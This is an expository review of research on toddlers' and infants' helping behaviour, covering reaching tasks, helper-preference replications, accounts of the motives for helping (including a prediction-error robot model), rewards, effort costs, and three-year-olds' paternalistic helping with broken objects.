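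Neither Grossmann and colleagues nor Paz and colleagues included a control condition. Grossmann and colleagues relied on the controls in the earlier study of 14-month-olds because they wanted to explain differences between children. The two studies therefore measured how often toddlers return an object, but not how many would have picked it up anyway. *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour* lists a study by Dunfield and colleagues among the replications of the reaching task.

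There is less evidence for the other kinds of problem. Bridgers and Gweon note that most later studies used only tasks already known to produce a lot of helping. One exception is *Better Language — Faster Helper*, which used a version of the spoon task with toddlers living in families and in institutions. The children either returned the spoon within a minute or not at all.

Children with atypical social development have also helped in reaching tasks. Liebal, Colombi and colleagues (2007), in *Helping and Cooperation in Children with Autism*, found that children with autism and children with developmental delay both helped an experimenter reach her goals, but fewer of the children with autism succeeded at cooperative tasks. Among the typically developing 14-month-olds, too, how often children helped did not predict how well they cooperated. Responding to one person's goal may therefore require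 less than coordinating with a partner.

Helping becomes more common during the second year. In Vreden and colleagues' British and Ugandan samples, the odds that an infant would return a dropped object roughly tripled between 16 and 22 months. Paz and colleagues found no overall rise between 18 and 36 months. About three-quarters of children helped in at least one of two tasks, but the tasks differed between the two ages, so the older children may have faced harder problems.

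As toddlers get older, they also depend less on seeing an adult reach for an object. In Paz and colleagues' study, the experimenter was supposed to look at her pen and say "my pen" before reaching for it. When she followed this order, 84% of the 18-month-olds who helped did so before she reached. Even at this age, then, children can help without seeing a reach, at least when the adult names what she wants. *Toddlers Help Anonymously* reports that children of 25 and 28 months will help without any of these cues, even when the adult is facing away and does not know that anything is wrong.

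## What infants understand about helping

A toddler who puts a dropped marker into a man's hand is useful to him, but may not be trying to help. Helping in the strict sense requires a second-order goal, which is a goal about someone else's goal. The helper wants the other person to achieve their goal, or to achieve it more easily.

A toddler who hands a man the marker he is reaching for may have aims other than helping him. One who wants a clear floor would be just as happy to drop the marker in a box. One who is copying the man would reach out as he did, and might then keep the marker. A toddler might also have picked up the man's goal from watching him and want to see the action finished for its own sake. If the man then changes his mind and takes a pencil instead, that toddler still has a reason to give him the marker, but a toddler who wants him to reach his goal no longer does.

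Schlingloff-Nemecz, Pomiechowska and colleagues (2025), in *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility*, define helping in terms of the naive utility calculus, in which people weigh rewards against costs. On their definition, the helper's reward is an increase in the other person's utility. One way to write this is:

U(helper) = w × ΔU(other) − C(helper)

ΔU(other) is how much the action raises the other person's utility, either by increasing their gains or by reducing their costs. The weight w is how much the helper cares about that increase, and C(helper) is the action's cost to the helper. Moving a rock out of someone's path therefore counts as helping even if that person could have walked around it. If two rocks take the same effort to move, the helper should move the one that saves the other person more effort.

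Children may start with a simpler idea of helping. They might think it means enabling someone to succeed where they would otherwise fail, so saving someone a detour would not count. Or they might see it as joint action, in which everyone works towards an outcome they all want.

### Knowing what someone wants and handing it over

In *Goal attributions and instrumental helping at 14 and 24 months of age*, Hobbs and Spelke (2015) tested whether toddlers who know what a person wants use that knowledge to help. They first ran a version of Woodward's looking-time test, in which 18 toddlers aged about 14 months linked a woman's repeated reaches to a particular toy, either a ball or a teddy bear.

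Other children saw similar reaches and then had a chance to help. The toys moved to the child's side of a platform, where the woman couldn't see or reach them. She held out an open palm and said, "Can you help me?" She thanked the child for either toy. The table shows how often, on average, children gave her each toy over four trials. Each group had 18 children, and the older children sometimes gave her both toys.

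| Age | Reaches the child had watched | Gave the toy she had reached for | Gave the other toy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 3 for each pair of toys | 1.28 trials | 1.61 trials |
| 14 months | 6 to 12 | 1.83 trials | 1.28 trials |
| 24 months | 3 for each pair of toys | 2.78 trials | 1.56 trials |

Only the 24-month-olds reliably favoured the toy she had reached for, and even they did not clearly favour it at first. On the first trial in which they gave her anything, ten chose that toy, seven chose the other and one gave both. The 14-month-olds gave her something in 72% of trials after three reaches and 82% after the longer series, but they did not reliably choose the toy she had reached for.

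Toddlers did better when the woman could see the toys and reached for one as she asked. Of 36 toddlers aged 14 months, 24 gave her that toy the first time they gave her anything, and the group reliably favoured it over all four trials. This makes it unlikely that the toddlers in the earlier tests wanted to see her play with something new, or thought she would like the other toy better. Which toy she had reached for earlier made no reliable difference.

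Hobbs and Spelke suggest two main explanations for why toddlers can know a person's goal without helping to achieve it. Toddlers may think that a person wants a toy while reaching for it, but not expect the person to still want it once it has moved. Or they may not yet understand that helping means serving the other person's goal. Even without this understanding, a toddler can hand over a toy that someone is reaching for simply by reaching for it too.

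It is also possible that toddlers understand both things but can't use what they know while planning an action. Two-and-a-half-year-olds show a similar gap when a ball rolls behind a screen towards a barrier. They sometimes search for it on the far side of the barrier, yet they look longer if the screen opens to show it there. Hobbs and Spelke think this explanation fits their results less well, because toddlers in the looking-time test used the woman's earlier reaches without difficulty. But those toddlers did not have to plan an action, so their success is consistent with the explanation.

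The experiments do not rule out some ability at 14 months. After the longer series of reaches, toddlers gave the right toy slightly more often than the wrong one, and a group of 18 is too small to exclude a modest preference. The test in which the woman reached for a different toy from before is also hard to interpret. If she wanted the ball earlier but is now straining towards the bear, a good helper gives her the bear, so toddlers who ignored her earlier reaches may have been right to do so.

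### Helping a ball over a barrier

At least by 17 months, infants do not seem to need a human arm to prompt them to help. In *Infants Help a Non-Human Agent*, Kenward and Gredebäck (2013) showed 60 infants a yellow ball with fabric eyes, which a hidden experimenter moved with a magnet under the table. The ball travelled towards a barrier of three wooden blocks, moved back and forth along it, and then began knocking into it. On the far side were a pink ball and an empty yellow shape that looked like a place for the yellow ball to sit. After five knocks, the parent moved the infant close enough to pick up the yellow ball.

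In the control condition, only the middle block was present. The ball moved the same way, but it could have gone around the block and did not, so the block was not obviously stopping it. Infants moved the ball past the barrier in 15% of full-barrier trials and 5% of single-block trials.

Kenward and Gredebäck designed the experiment to test a theory about empathy. According to this theory, seeing someone move activates the observer's own plan for making the same movement, a process called direct matching. This lets the observer share in the other person's situation, which leads to concern and then to helping. A ball has no arms or face for an infant to match, so if infants help it, direct matching cannot be a requirement for helping at this age. It could still play a part when infants help people, as the low rates of helping in this experiment might suggest.

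The evidence that the infants were helping is fairly weak. In the full-barrier condition, 12 of 30 infants moved the ball across at least once, compared with 7 of 30 in the control condition, a difference that chance could easily produce. The result depends on how often infants moved the ball rather than on how many of them did. They may also have moved it more often because lifting a ball past three blocks is more fun than lifting it past one. The parents could have influenced their infants, since they knew that the study was about helping, but they did not know that there were two conditions and held their infants only by the waist.

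Even if the infants were responding to the ball's problem, they may have adopted its goal without wanting to help it. Kenward and Gredebäck call this goal contagion. They doubt that it had much influence because infants copied the ball's own movements in only 6% of trials in either condition. But an infant who had adopted the goal of getting the ball across would not need to knock it against the blocks first, so the low rate of copying is limited evidence against contagion.

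### Whether infants expect help to save effort

If infants understand helping as a second-order goal, they should expect a helper to do things useful to the other person. Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues tested this in three experiments, each with 24 infants aged 12 months. In their animations, a yellow circle took a long way round a wall to reach a strawberry. When a green square was present, it cleared a gap in the wall so the circle could take a shorter path.

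The researchers then showed the infants two new events and compared how long the infants looked at each. They summarised the evidence with a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the results are if the predicted effect exists than if it does not.

| What differed between the two events | Looking at the sensible event | Looking at the odd event | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The square opened the shorter path or a longer one | 17.8 seconds | 20.8 seconds | 0.54 |
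| The square moved an obstacle in the circle's way or one that was not | 16.4 seconds | 15.9 seconds | 0.11 |
| The circle took the direct path or a needless detour | 10.0 seconds | 17.3 seconds | 324 |

The infants clearly expected the circle to take the direct path, so they evidently understood that it was after the strawberry and could make sense of the animations. But there was no sign that they expected the square to be useful. A Bayes factor of 0.11 means the results were about nine times more probable if infants had no such expectation. The factor of 0.54 is close enough to 1 that it is only weak evidence either way.

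These results do not rule out that infants have a simpler idea of helping, as making something possible. In the first experiment, both of the square's actions let the circle reach the strawberry, so an infant with this idea would have no reason to find either one odd. In the second, the circle could have reached the strawberry without help, so neither action made anything newly possible. The infants may also have lost track of how the square's action affected the circle, since this requires them to compare the circle's possible routes as well as watch the square.

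Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues then tested 64 Hungarian-speaking three-year-olds over video calls. The children met a green circle called a kobo, which likes apples and sometimes has to go around rocks to get them. In two trials, rocks blocked both a near gap and a far gap in a wall, and the experimenter asked the child which rock to move to help the kobo. Children chose the rock that gave the kobo the shorter path in 59% of responses when there was one apple and 45% when there were two. Neither figure differed reliably from the 50% expected by chance.

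In the other two trials, two more kobos each moved a rock, and the children were asked which had helped. One always opened a shorter path to an apple. When the other moved a rock that made no difference, 61% of responses named the real helper, which is only just distinguishable from chance. When the other blocked the short path, the figure was 64%. Children seemed to use "help" somewhat loosely at first. In the trial with the irrelevant rock, 33 of the 64 first said that both kobos had helped, compared with four when one had blocked the path.

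Three-year-olds therefore had some idea of who had been useful, but did not themselves choose the most useful way to help. When they had to move a rock, the kobo could not reach an apple until one of the gaps was open. Moving either rock therefore helped it, so their choice was not necessarily a mistake. The children may have stopped looking once they had found a way to help, or had trouble comparing two actions that had not yet happened.

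Preschoolers were asked who had helped the kobo reach an apple that it could have reached alone. Children who named the agent that shortened its path must have counted saved effort as help, which is evidence against the idea that helping only means making something possible. Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues conclude that preschoolers understand helping as raising someone else's utility. The percentages support this only modestly, and the questions about who had helped always came last, when the children had already had some practice.

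### Whether infants prefer helpers

Researchers have also studied how infants respond when they watch one character help another. In 2007, Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom showed infants a climber that tried and failed to get up a steep hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When the infants could reach for either character, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds chose the helper.

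Critics soon noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill after being helped. In a 2012 experiment, infants preferred the hinderer if the climber bounced after being pushed down. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, replied with new versions of the task that varied where the climber looked. Infants preferred the helper even without any bouncing, and their preference depended on whether the climber looked towards its goal. That would make sense if infants need a cue to the climber's goal before they can see a push as help.

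Other laboratories had trouble finding the preference. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, used animated videos and took detailed advice from Hamlin, but only 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper.

*Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, 2025) reports a replication in 37 laboratories on five continents. The laboratories tested 1,018 infants aged five and a half to ten and a half months, and the analysis included 567 of them. In the social condition, 49.3% preferred the helper. In a control condition, the characters pushed an inanimate object up or down the hill, and 55.9% preferred the one that pushed it up. Neither percentage differed reliably from chance, and the two did not differ reliably from each other.

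This is strong evidence that most infants of this age do not prefer the helper in the hill task. If the 567 infants were divided about equally between the conditions, the margin of error is around six percentage points, so a true preference close to the original one is very unlikely. Infants could still have a small preference or develop one later. The laboratories also excluded more than four in ten infants, so the result applies only to those who could complete the procedure.

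The null result does not show that infants fail to recognise helping, because an infant could understand that one character helped and still reach for either. It also does not weaken the evidence that 10-month-olds recognise the goal of a failed reach, or that toddlers hand over objects that adults cannot reach, because those findings come from different tests that do not depend on infants liking helpers.

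### Other helpers, including those who fail

In another well-known task, a puppet struggles to open a box with a toy inside. A second puppet helps lift the lid, and a third slams it shut. The original study found that 75% of nine-month-olds chose the helper. *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers* (Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues, 2015) reports two failed attempts to replicate this result.

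*Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (Woo, Tsang and Hamlin, 2026) reports newer evidence of a preference for helpers, from three online experiments with 141 infants. The infants watched a puppet lose its ball. In the first experiment, they looked more at a puppet that always returned the ball than at one that always took it away. In the other two, some puppets acted out of character once and in character four times. The results were mixed when the out-of-character action came last, and infants showed no preference when it came first. Looking at a puppet is a less direct sign of liking it than reaching for it.

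Woo, Tsang and Hamlin cite meta-analyses to argue that the preference for helpers is robust overall. But the main meta-analysis dates from 2018, so it cannot include the multi-laboratory replication.

Infants may prefer helpers without understanding second-order goals. In both the hill task and the box task, the helper moves much like the character it helps, so infants may just like characters that copy others. Woo and Spelke (2023), in *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents who help others*, tried to remove this cue. A bear struggled to open a box, opened it with help from two rabbits in turn, and took out a toy. The toy was then swapped with one from a second box while the rabbits watched. One rabbit opened the original box, and the other opened the box that now held the bear's toy. The show stopped there, so the bear's reaction could not influence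 the infants.

Fifteen-month-olds preferred the rabbit that had given the bear access to its toy. Eight-month-olds preferred the one that opened the original box, as if the bear's goal were to open that box. The younger infants might also have been responding to which rabbit repeated an earlier action, so the researchers ran further experiments to separate these explanations. They conclude that children judge helpers differently as they learn that people do one thing in order to do another. The four experiments involved 136 children in total, so the work needs replication at roughly the scale of the hill task.

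A good helper must also know what the other person wants. Hobbs and Spelke describe a 2013 experiment in which 10-month-olds saw a character repeatedly choose one of two objects while two others watched. Barriers then blocked both objects, and each onlooker lifted one barrier. Infants preferred the onlooker that had freed the chosen object, but not if the onlookers had missed the earlier choices. It is odd that 10-month-olds can keep track of what each onlooker saw and did when 14-month-olds cannot reliably hand over the right toy. Choosing between two onlookers may be easier than working out what to do oneself. Alternatively, infants may favour characters whose actions match what they have seen others do, without thinking of anyone as helping.

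Helpers who try and fail offer a more direct test, because they still have the second-order goal, but an infant who judges by results will see no help. Hamlin reported in 2013 that 8-month-olds preferred characters that had tried to help over characters that had tried to hinder, whether or not the attempts had succeeded, while 5-month-olds did not. Experiments of this kind have been small. *The Development of Infants' Sensitivity to Behavioral Intentions* (2015) divided 32 twelve-month-olds between successful and failed helping, then divided each group again by whether a character approached the helper or the hinderer. That left eight infants for each combination, and the study excluded 21 others, mostly for fussiness or inattention.

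## Why young children help

A toddler who hands a stranger's marker back to him gets nothing obvious in return. The toddler may be concerned for the stranger, enjoy joining in what he is doing, want to see his action completed, or have learned from parents that adults like to be helped. Psychologists have defended all four explanations, and most experiments fit more than one.

### Four accounts of the motive

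Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello believe that toddlers help out of concern for others. In *The roots of human altruism* (2009), they describe infants as naturally altruistic and argue that upbringing becomes important later, as children deal with a wider range of people and situations. Robert Hepach, who has worked with Tomasello, reasons that a child who is concerned about someone should want that person to be helped, no matter who helps.

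Jeremy Carpendale, Audun Dahl and Markus Paulus think toddlers at first help mainly because they enjoy joining in what others do. Carpendale and Wallbridge (2023), in *From action to ethics*, trace this idea to Harriet Rheingold, who studied toddlers joining in housework in the early 1980s. They describe a 10-month-old who saw his mother massaging his father's sore back, stopped nursing and began to rub it too, but they doubt that he understood this as comforting. Paulus (2019), in *Is young children's helping affected by helpees' need?*, cites observations of toddlers who put laundry into a box and soon take it out again. Dahl and Paulus propose that children begin with an interest in being with others and in seeing actions completed, develop real concern for others by the end of the second year, and feel an obligation to help at 3 to 4 years.

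On another view, a child who sees an action fail takes over its goal, or simply wants events to turn out as expected. Nagai (2019), in *Predictive learning*, describes a robot that "helps" in this way, based on a model she developed with Jimmy Baraglia and Minoru Asada. It works as follows:

1. The robot learns to reach for a toy car and push it, and to reach for a marker and cover it.
2. When a person begins one of these actions, the robot predicts the outcome as if it were acting itself.
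3. It compares what happens with what it predicted. If the person succeeds, the two match and the robot does nothing.
4. If the person fails, the mismatch grows, and the robot performs the predicted action to remove it.

The mismatch is called the prediction error, and Nagai writes it as:

e(t+1) = s(t+1) − ŝ(t+1)

s(t+1) is what the robot senses at the next moment, and ŝ(t+1) is what it predicted it would sense. When a man could not reach the car to push it, the prediction error rose and the robot pushed the car for him. Nagai calls the motive non-social because the robot does not aim to benefit anyone.

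The robot does not distinguish its own actions from other people's. Nagai notes that if a person tried to pull the car towards himself, the robot would pull it towards itself. A toddler who worked this way would pick up a man's marker and keep it, whereas even 14-month-olds usually hand it straight over. To explain that, the model would have to predict that the marker ends up in the man's hand specifically.

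The remaining account is that children learn to help from their caregivers. *How, not whether* (2018), a review, argues that researchers should stop asking whether other people contribute to infants' helping and study how they do. According to the review, families support infants' helping from the first year, and not only by teaching and rewarding it. This account is mostly about where the motive comes from, so it can be combined with the others. For example, a child whose parents encourage helping might come to enjoy it, or to care more about the people helped.

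The table shows what each account predicts in four situations that researchers have tested. Several entries are inferences from the accounts, because their supporters have not always made these predictions themselves.

| Account | Someone else helps first | Helping earns a reward | Helping is costly | No one is watching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for the other person | The child is satisfied | A reward is unnecessary and may weaken the motive | The child still helps if the need seems worth the cost | The child helps just as much |
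| Pleasure in joining in | The child may be disappointed, or may lose interest | A toy is unnecessary, but a friendly response may encourage the child | The child helps if taking part is more fun than the alternative | The child helps less, as there is nobody to interact with |
| Taking over an unfinished goal | The child is satisfied | A reward makes no difference | The child helps if completing the action is worth the effort | The child helps just as much |
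| Encouragement from caregivers | The child may miss the chance of approval | Praise increases helping, especially in beginners | Past encouragement makes the child more willing | The child helps less, unless helping has become a habit |

### When someone else helps first

*Young Children Are Intrinsically Motivated to See Others Helped* (Hepach, Vaish and Tomasello, 2012) used pupil size to study what children want. Pupils widen when a person is aroused, whether the feeling is pleasant or unpleasant. Thirty-six two-year-olds watched a man drop either the last can for a tower or the crayon he was drawing with. Each child then met the man in person as he reached for the object. One group could help him. Parents held back the children in the other two groups. In one of these, a second adult helped the man, and in the other, nobody did. Before and after the meeting, a camera measured the children's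 pupils while they looked at the same pattern of coloured bubbles.

When nobody had helped, the children's pupils were on average 11% wider after the meeting than before. The increase was only 4% whether the child or the other adult had helped. Parents restrained the children in both of the groups that could not help, so being held back does not explain the difference. Hepach and colleagues conclude that toddlers want the person to be helped and do not mind who gets the credit.

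The children might also have wanted to see the action completed. Hepach and colleagues reply that 18- and 25-month-olds in an earlier study were more likely to help someone they felt sorry for, even though an action is just as unfinished whoever performs it. In their own procedure, the man did not go on with the tower or the drawing even after he got his can or crayon back, yet the children were calmer. They do not seem to have needed to see the whole task finished, though they may have wanted to see him complete his reach.

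Pletti, Scheel and Paulus (2017), in *Intrinsic Altruism or Social Motivation*, argue that the result fits the other accounts equally well. A child who hoped to join in might calm down once someone else picked up the can, because there was no longer anything to join. Pupils also widen with surprise, attention and mental effort, so the children who saw nobody help may just have been keeping an unresolved event in mind.

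Two later experiments by Hepach's group have not settled the matter. In one, 12 objects lay on the floor, and an adult needed only half of them for her task. Children with wider pupils started picking things up sooner, but they were no more likely to begin with an object she needed. Pletti and colleagues think this looks more like a wish to play with the adult than a wish to meet her need. In the other experiment, two- and three-year-olds were led to think they had spilled water on the adult's things. Their pupils were wider when someone else handed over a towel than when they did it themselves. Hepach's group interprets this as guilt, while Pletti and colleagues think it shows that children care about their own part in events. Both could easily be true of a child who feels responsible for an accident.

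*Young Children Want to See Others Get the Help They Need* (Hepach, Vaish and colleagues, 2016) provides the best support for concern as a motive for helping. In an experiment with 64 children, arousal rose when an adult responded inappropriately to another adult's need, but not in a control condition without a social need. A wish to keep things tidy does not easily explain this. But the wrong sort of help is also unexpected, so the prediction-error account would also predict a reaction to it.

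### Rewards, praise and orders

If toddlers help because they want to, rewarding them should be unnecessary and might backfire. Warneken and Tomasello tested this in *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds* (2008) by dividing 36 toddlers into three groups. Depending on the group, the experimenter responded to a child who returned a dropped object by giving the child a cube for a popular jingling toy, by thanking and praising the child, or by silently taking the object. After each child had helped five times, the researchers stopped the rewards and praise and gave the child nine more chances to help, which now meant leaving an attractive musical toy.

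The researchers later used almost the same procedure with two-year-olds to study the influence of other adults. In *Parental Presence and Encouragement Do Not Influence Helping in Young Children* (Warneken and Tomasello, 2013), one experiment varied what the parent did and the other varied what a second experimenter did. The table shows how often children helped after the rewards, parents and instructions were gone.

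| Age | What happened during the first phase | Children | Later helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 months | The child received a toy cube for helping | 12 | 53% |
| 20 months | The adult praised the child | 12 | 81% |
| 20 months | The adult did not respond | 12 | 89% |
| 24 months | A parent encouraged the child | 12 | 84% |
| 24 months | A parent watched in silence | 12 | 89% |
| 24 months | The parent was out of the room | 12 | 92% |
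| 24 months | An experimenter ordered the child to help | 16 | 65% |
| 24 months | An experimenter gently asked the child to help | 16 | 75% |
| 24 months | No third person was in the room | 16 | 72% |

Only the toy cubes reliably reduced helping. Warneken and Tomasello explain the drop as overjustification, in which a reward for something people already like doing makes them see it as a means to the reward. The children may also have helped less because they were disappointed when the cubes stopped coming, which would not require any change in how they saw helping. Children who had received no response at all still helped in 89% of trials, so they did not need a reward to keep helping.

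Rewards can increase helping at other ages. *Preschoolers' Helping Motivations* describes a study in which more 4- to 5-year-olds helped when adults promised them something in return. The review suggests that a promise encourages children to help, while a reward given afterwards leads them to think they helped for the reward. But the 20-month-olds had also been promised something, since the experimenter held out the cube as she reached. It may matter more that the preschoolers were tested while the reward was still on offer, and the toddlers after the cubes had gone. Even while the cubes were on offer, the toddlers who could get them took about as many trials to help five times as the toddlers who got no response.

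These results come from children who were already keen to help. The researchers ended the session for any child who helped fewer than five times in the first phase, which excluded 19 children in the two experiments with two-year-olds. Praise and encouragement could not raise helping much among children who already helped in most trials. Praise and encouragement might do more for a shy child or one who has hardly begun to help.

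### How much toddlers will do to help

Two-year-olds will often leave toys they enjoy to return a dropped pen. In the experiment with parents, they had a ball pool, a toy tractor and a rocking toy car, and in 87% of trials they were playing with these just before the adult dropped something. They still helped most of the time. In the experiment with orders, they also had to walk around a barrier, and they helped less often. The adult also gave fewer cues, so it is unclear how much of the decrease was due to the barrier.

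Radovanovic, Solby and colleagues (2025), in *Toddlers' Helping Behavior Is Affected by the Effortful Costs Associated With Helping*, varied effort more systematically. They gave 48 Canadian children aged 21 to 36 months four tasks that differed in how hard the child had to lift, how hard they had to push, how much they had to think and how many steps they had to complete. When helping took less effort, children were more likely to help, did so more readily, and were more likely to put the other person's needs first.

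The researchers also considered how hard each task was for the individual child, since the same load may be harder for one two-year-old than for another. Older children, and children for whom the task was easier, helped more when helping took a lot of effort. Neither age nor individual difficulty predicted helping when it took little effort. Simple tasks such as handing over a pen may therefore reveal little about how willing a child is to make an effort for someone else.

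The naive utility calculus would predict sensitivity to effort whatever the child's motive, because a child can weigh effort against concern for another person, the fun of joining in, or the satisfaction of seeing an action completed. Permanently giving up something valuable is harder to explain as fun. In *Altruistic food sharing behavior by human infants after a hunger manipulation*, 23 infants gave fruit to an adult who was begging for it, and ten of them did so on every trial. But these infants were sharing, and toddlers who share readily are not necessarily the ones who help.

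### When no one is watching

Toddlers might help to please their parents or to make a good impression. Two-year-olds helped about as often when their parents were out of the room, so pleasing their parents is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The adult they helped could still see them, however, so this result doesn't rule out a wish to make a good impression.

*Toddlers Help Anonymously* reports an attempt to remove even that audience. An adult accidentally dropped a ball into a box and could get it back only if an 18-month-old lifted a handle on the other side. Depending on the group, the adult was friendly and made eye contact, ignored the child, or sat behind a curtain with only a hand visible. For comparison, other children saw the adult throw the ball in as part of a game. Each of the six groups had 24 children, and the table shows how many lifted the handle in the first two trials.

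| The adult | Had lost the ball by accident | Was playing a game |
|---|---|---|
| Made eye contact | 10 of 24 | 17 of 24 |
| Ignored the child | 9 of 24 | 14 of 24 |
| Was behind a curtain | 9 of 24 | 9 of 24 |

The children were less interested in the game when they could not see their partner, but helped about equally often in all three conditions. The researchers conclude that toddlers help whether or not anyone can give them credit for it. The joining-in account does not predict this pattern, because a child who wants company should prefer an adult who is looking at them.

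The curtain results in the table are less convincing when the game and helping conditions are compared. When the adult was hidden, as many children lifted the handle for a game as for someone who had lost a ball, so this comparison gives no sign that they were responding to a need. When the adult was friendly, more children joined the game than helped. Some may have lifted the handle simply because they liked doing it.

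A second experiment in *Toddlers Help Anonymously* addressed this problem with 48 other 18-month-olds. While the adult was out of the room, a hidden string pulled one of her objects off a table. Toddlers helped as often as when she was in the room with her back turned. In a control condition, the adult had been throwing such objects away, so a child who picked one up would not have been helping her. The researchers take the results as evidence that the children were not just tidying up. Helping an absent adult counts against the idea that toddlers help only for company, though they could have learned at home that adults like to find their things back on the table.

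### What happens before the test

Before most helping experiments, an adult plays with the child to put the child at ease. Rodolfo Cortes Barragan and Carol Dweck suspected that this play affects the results. MindBlog's *Origins of human altruism* (2014) describes how they compared two kinds of play with one- and two-year-olds. In reciprocal play, the child and the adult shared one set of toys. In parallel play, each played separately with an identical set. Children helped much more after reciprocal play. In a second study, children also helped a new adult after reciprocal play with someone else.

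In his thesis, *Reciprocal play fuels the social construction of early altruism*, Barragan argues that reciprocal play leads children to expect kindness from others, and that playing this way with parents could be how they learn to help. A few minutes of play affect whether children help, though they can hardly have created the ability to do so. Toddlers' helping in the laboratory is therefore hard to treat as a direct measure of an inborn tendency. The children may still be concerned for others, since playing together may be what makes a child care about a stranger.

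Direct encouragement also seems to increase helping if it comes early enough. In 2017, Dahl and colleagues tested 69 infants aged 13 to 18 months and gave half of them encouragement and praise for helping. Among infants under 15 months, those who were encouraged helped about twice as often as the others, and they kept helping more in several later trials without encouragement. Older infants helped about equally often with or without it. This fits the finding that encouragement made no difference to two-year-olds, and suggests that it matters most when children are just starting to help.

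Evidence from families is harder to interpret. *Early social-cognitive development as a dynamic developmental system* reports that caregivers' encouragement and praise early in the second year are linked to children's helping, and Vreden and colleagues found a similar link between mothers' more insistent prompting and spontaneous helping in both Uganda and the United Kingdom. Parents may make children more helpful, but they also have more to praise when children are already helpful. An older study cited by Warneken and Tomasello found that toddlers whose parents more often rewarded them for complying with requests to help or share were less kind to other children two years later. The rewards may not have caused this, since parents may have been trying to encourage children who were less helpful to begin with.

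Children also learn to help by watching others. According to *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior*, 16-month-olds who see someone help are more likely to help in the same task, but not in others. The effect also depends on their earlier interactions with the person in need. They may be learning what to do in a particular situation more than developing a general wish to help.

### Whom toddlers help

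Toddlers do not help everyone equally, and a person's failed attempt to give them something can affect whom they choose to help. Kristen Dunfield and Valerie Kuhlmeier ran three experiments in 2010, each with 16 infants and two actresses, according to Medical Xpress (2010). In the first experiment, one actress refused to give the infant a toy, while the other tried to give it but failed. When the infants later had a chance to hand over a toy, they tended to give it to the actress who had tried.

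APS's *It's the Thought That Counts* describes another of the experiments, in which an actress who succeeded in giving the toy replaced the unwilling one. Infants were equally likely to help her and the actress who had tried but failed. APS concludes that by 21 months, infants pay more attention to what people mean to do than to what they achieve. The experiment included only 16 infants, so it could have missed a modest preference for the successful actress.

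The idea that infants take over other people's unfinished goals cannot alone explain this preference, because both actresses wanted the toy. The other accounts can explain it more easily. The infants may have felt more sympathy for the woman who had been kind to them, or expected her to be better company. They may also have learned to return favours, even unsuccessful ones.

Paulus tested whether children prefer to help the person who needs it more. In one task, two adults reached for the same fallen drumstick, but one had several more drumsticks beside her. Both looked at it and reached for it in the same way, so they seemed to want it equally even though one needed it more. Paulus gave six tasks like this to 48 children aged about a year and a half and 51 aged about three and a half.

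Over the six tasks, the younger children helped the adult in need 30 times and the other adult 40 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The older children helped the adult in need 88 times and the other one 62 times. Paulus concludes that children only gradually come to help because of other people's needs.

The finding is a problem for the claim that concern for need guides helping from the start, but it may also reflect how much the younger children understood. They had to notice that one adult had spare drumsticks and work out that she could do without the fallen one. They nearly always looked at both adults, but they may not have compared what each one had. The result also depends on 20 children, because 28 of the 48 never helped.

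### What remains in dispute

The disagreement is partly about age. Dahl and Paulus accept that children feel real concern for others by the end of the second year, so Hepach's pupil measurements, which are evidence of concern in two-year-olds, do not contradict them. To show that helping begins with concern, researchers would need similar evidence from 14- to 18-month-olds, who are just starting to help.

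Pletti and colleagues suggest letting children interact with an adult without helping. If arousal falls as much after a game as after helping, toddlers may mainly want company. They also propose testing children without any requests, because an adult who looks at the child or names the dropped object may be prompting the child to act. This criticism applies less to the 2012 experiment, in which children who helped did so after about six seconds on the first trial and four on the second.

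Researchers could test the prediction-error account by having toddlers watch an adult fail repeatedly. A learner can remove a mismatch between expectation and outcome by changing either one, and 10-month-olds stop looking ahead to a ball after watching a man miss it several times. If toddlers help only to make events match their expectations, they should become less inclined to help as failure becomes predictable. If they are concerned about the person, repeated failure should not make them less inclined to help, and might make them more inclined.

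Laboratory experiments cannot remove what children have already learned. Warneken and Tomasello acknowledge that two-year-olds may already have absorbed a norm of helping, which would influence them whether or not a parent is present. Carpendale and Wallbridge therefore want researchers to follow individual families closely and record how helping emerges from everyday routines. Such records could show which experiences usually come before a child's first helpful acts, but researchers would need experiments to find out which of them the child needed.

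## When what people ask for is not what they need

In most of the experiments so far, the adult reached for an object he wanted, and it was the right one for his purpose. But people sometimes ask for an object that won't meet their need. Suppose a woman wants a drink of water, points to a cup and asks a child to pass it, but the child knows that the cup has a hole in it. Whether the child should pass that cup depends on whether the child is trying to do what she asked or to help her get a drink.

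| What the child serves | In this example | What the child does |
|---|---|---|
| The literal request | "Pass me that cup" | Hands over the cup with the hole |
| The immediate aim | To have a cup she can fill | Hands over an intact cup |
| The further purpose | To drink | Brings an intact cup or, if there is none, a bottle |
| Her welfare | To stay well | Keeps the water from her if it is dirty |

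When someone drops a marker, all four usually lead to the same action, so a researcher cannot tell which one a toddler has in mind. They lead to different actions when people are mistaken or want something that is bad for them. Psychologists call it paternalistic helping when someone helps people get what serves them instead of what they asked for.

### Passing over a broken cup

Martin and Olson (2013), in *When kids know better*, gave three-year-olds pairs of objects, one that worked and one that did not. An experimenter explained what she wanted to do, then pointed to one object and asked for it. In the first study, 19 children handed over the requested object in 97.4% of trials when it worked, but in only 31.6% when it did not (BPS Research Digest, 2013). In those cases, they usually gave her the working one instead and often explained why.

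The children might simply have preferred intact objects, so in a second study the experimenter wanted the objects to throw them away. Children tended to give her whatever she asked for, broken or not. In a third study, she sometimes wanted a cup to cut a circle in play dough, which works even if the cup has a hole in the bottom. Children gave her the broken cup for this, but not for pouring water. They also warned her, without being asked, when she was about to use an object that would not work. The project was small, with a total of 58 children according to Nicholson's *Three-Year-Olds Know Better*.

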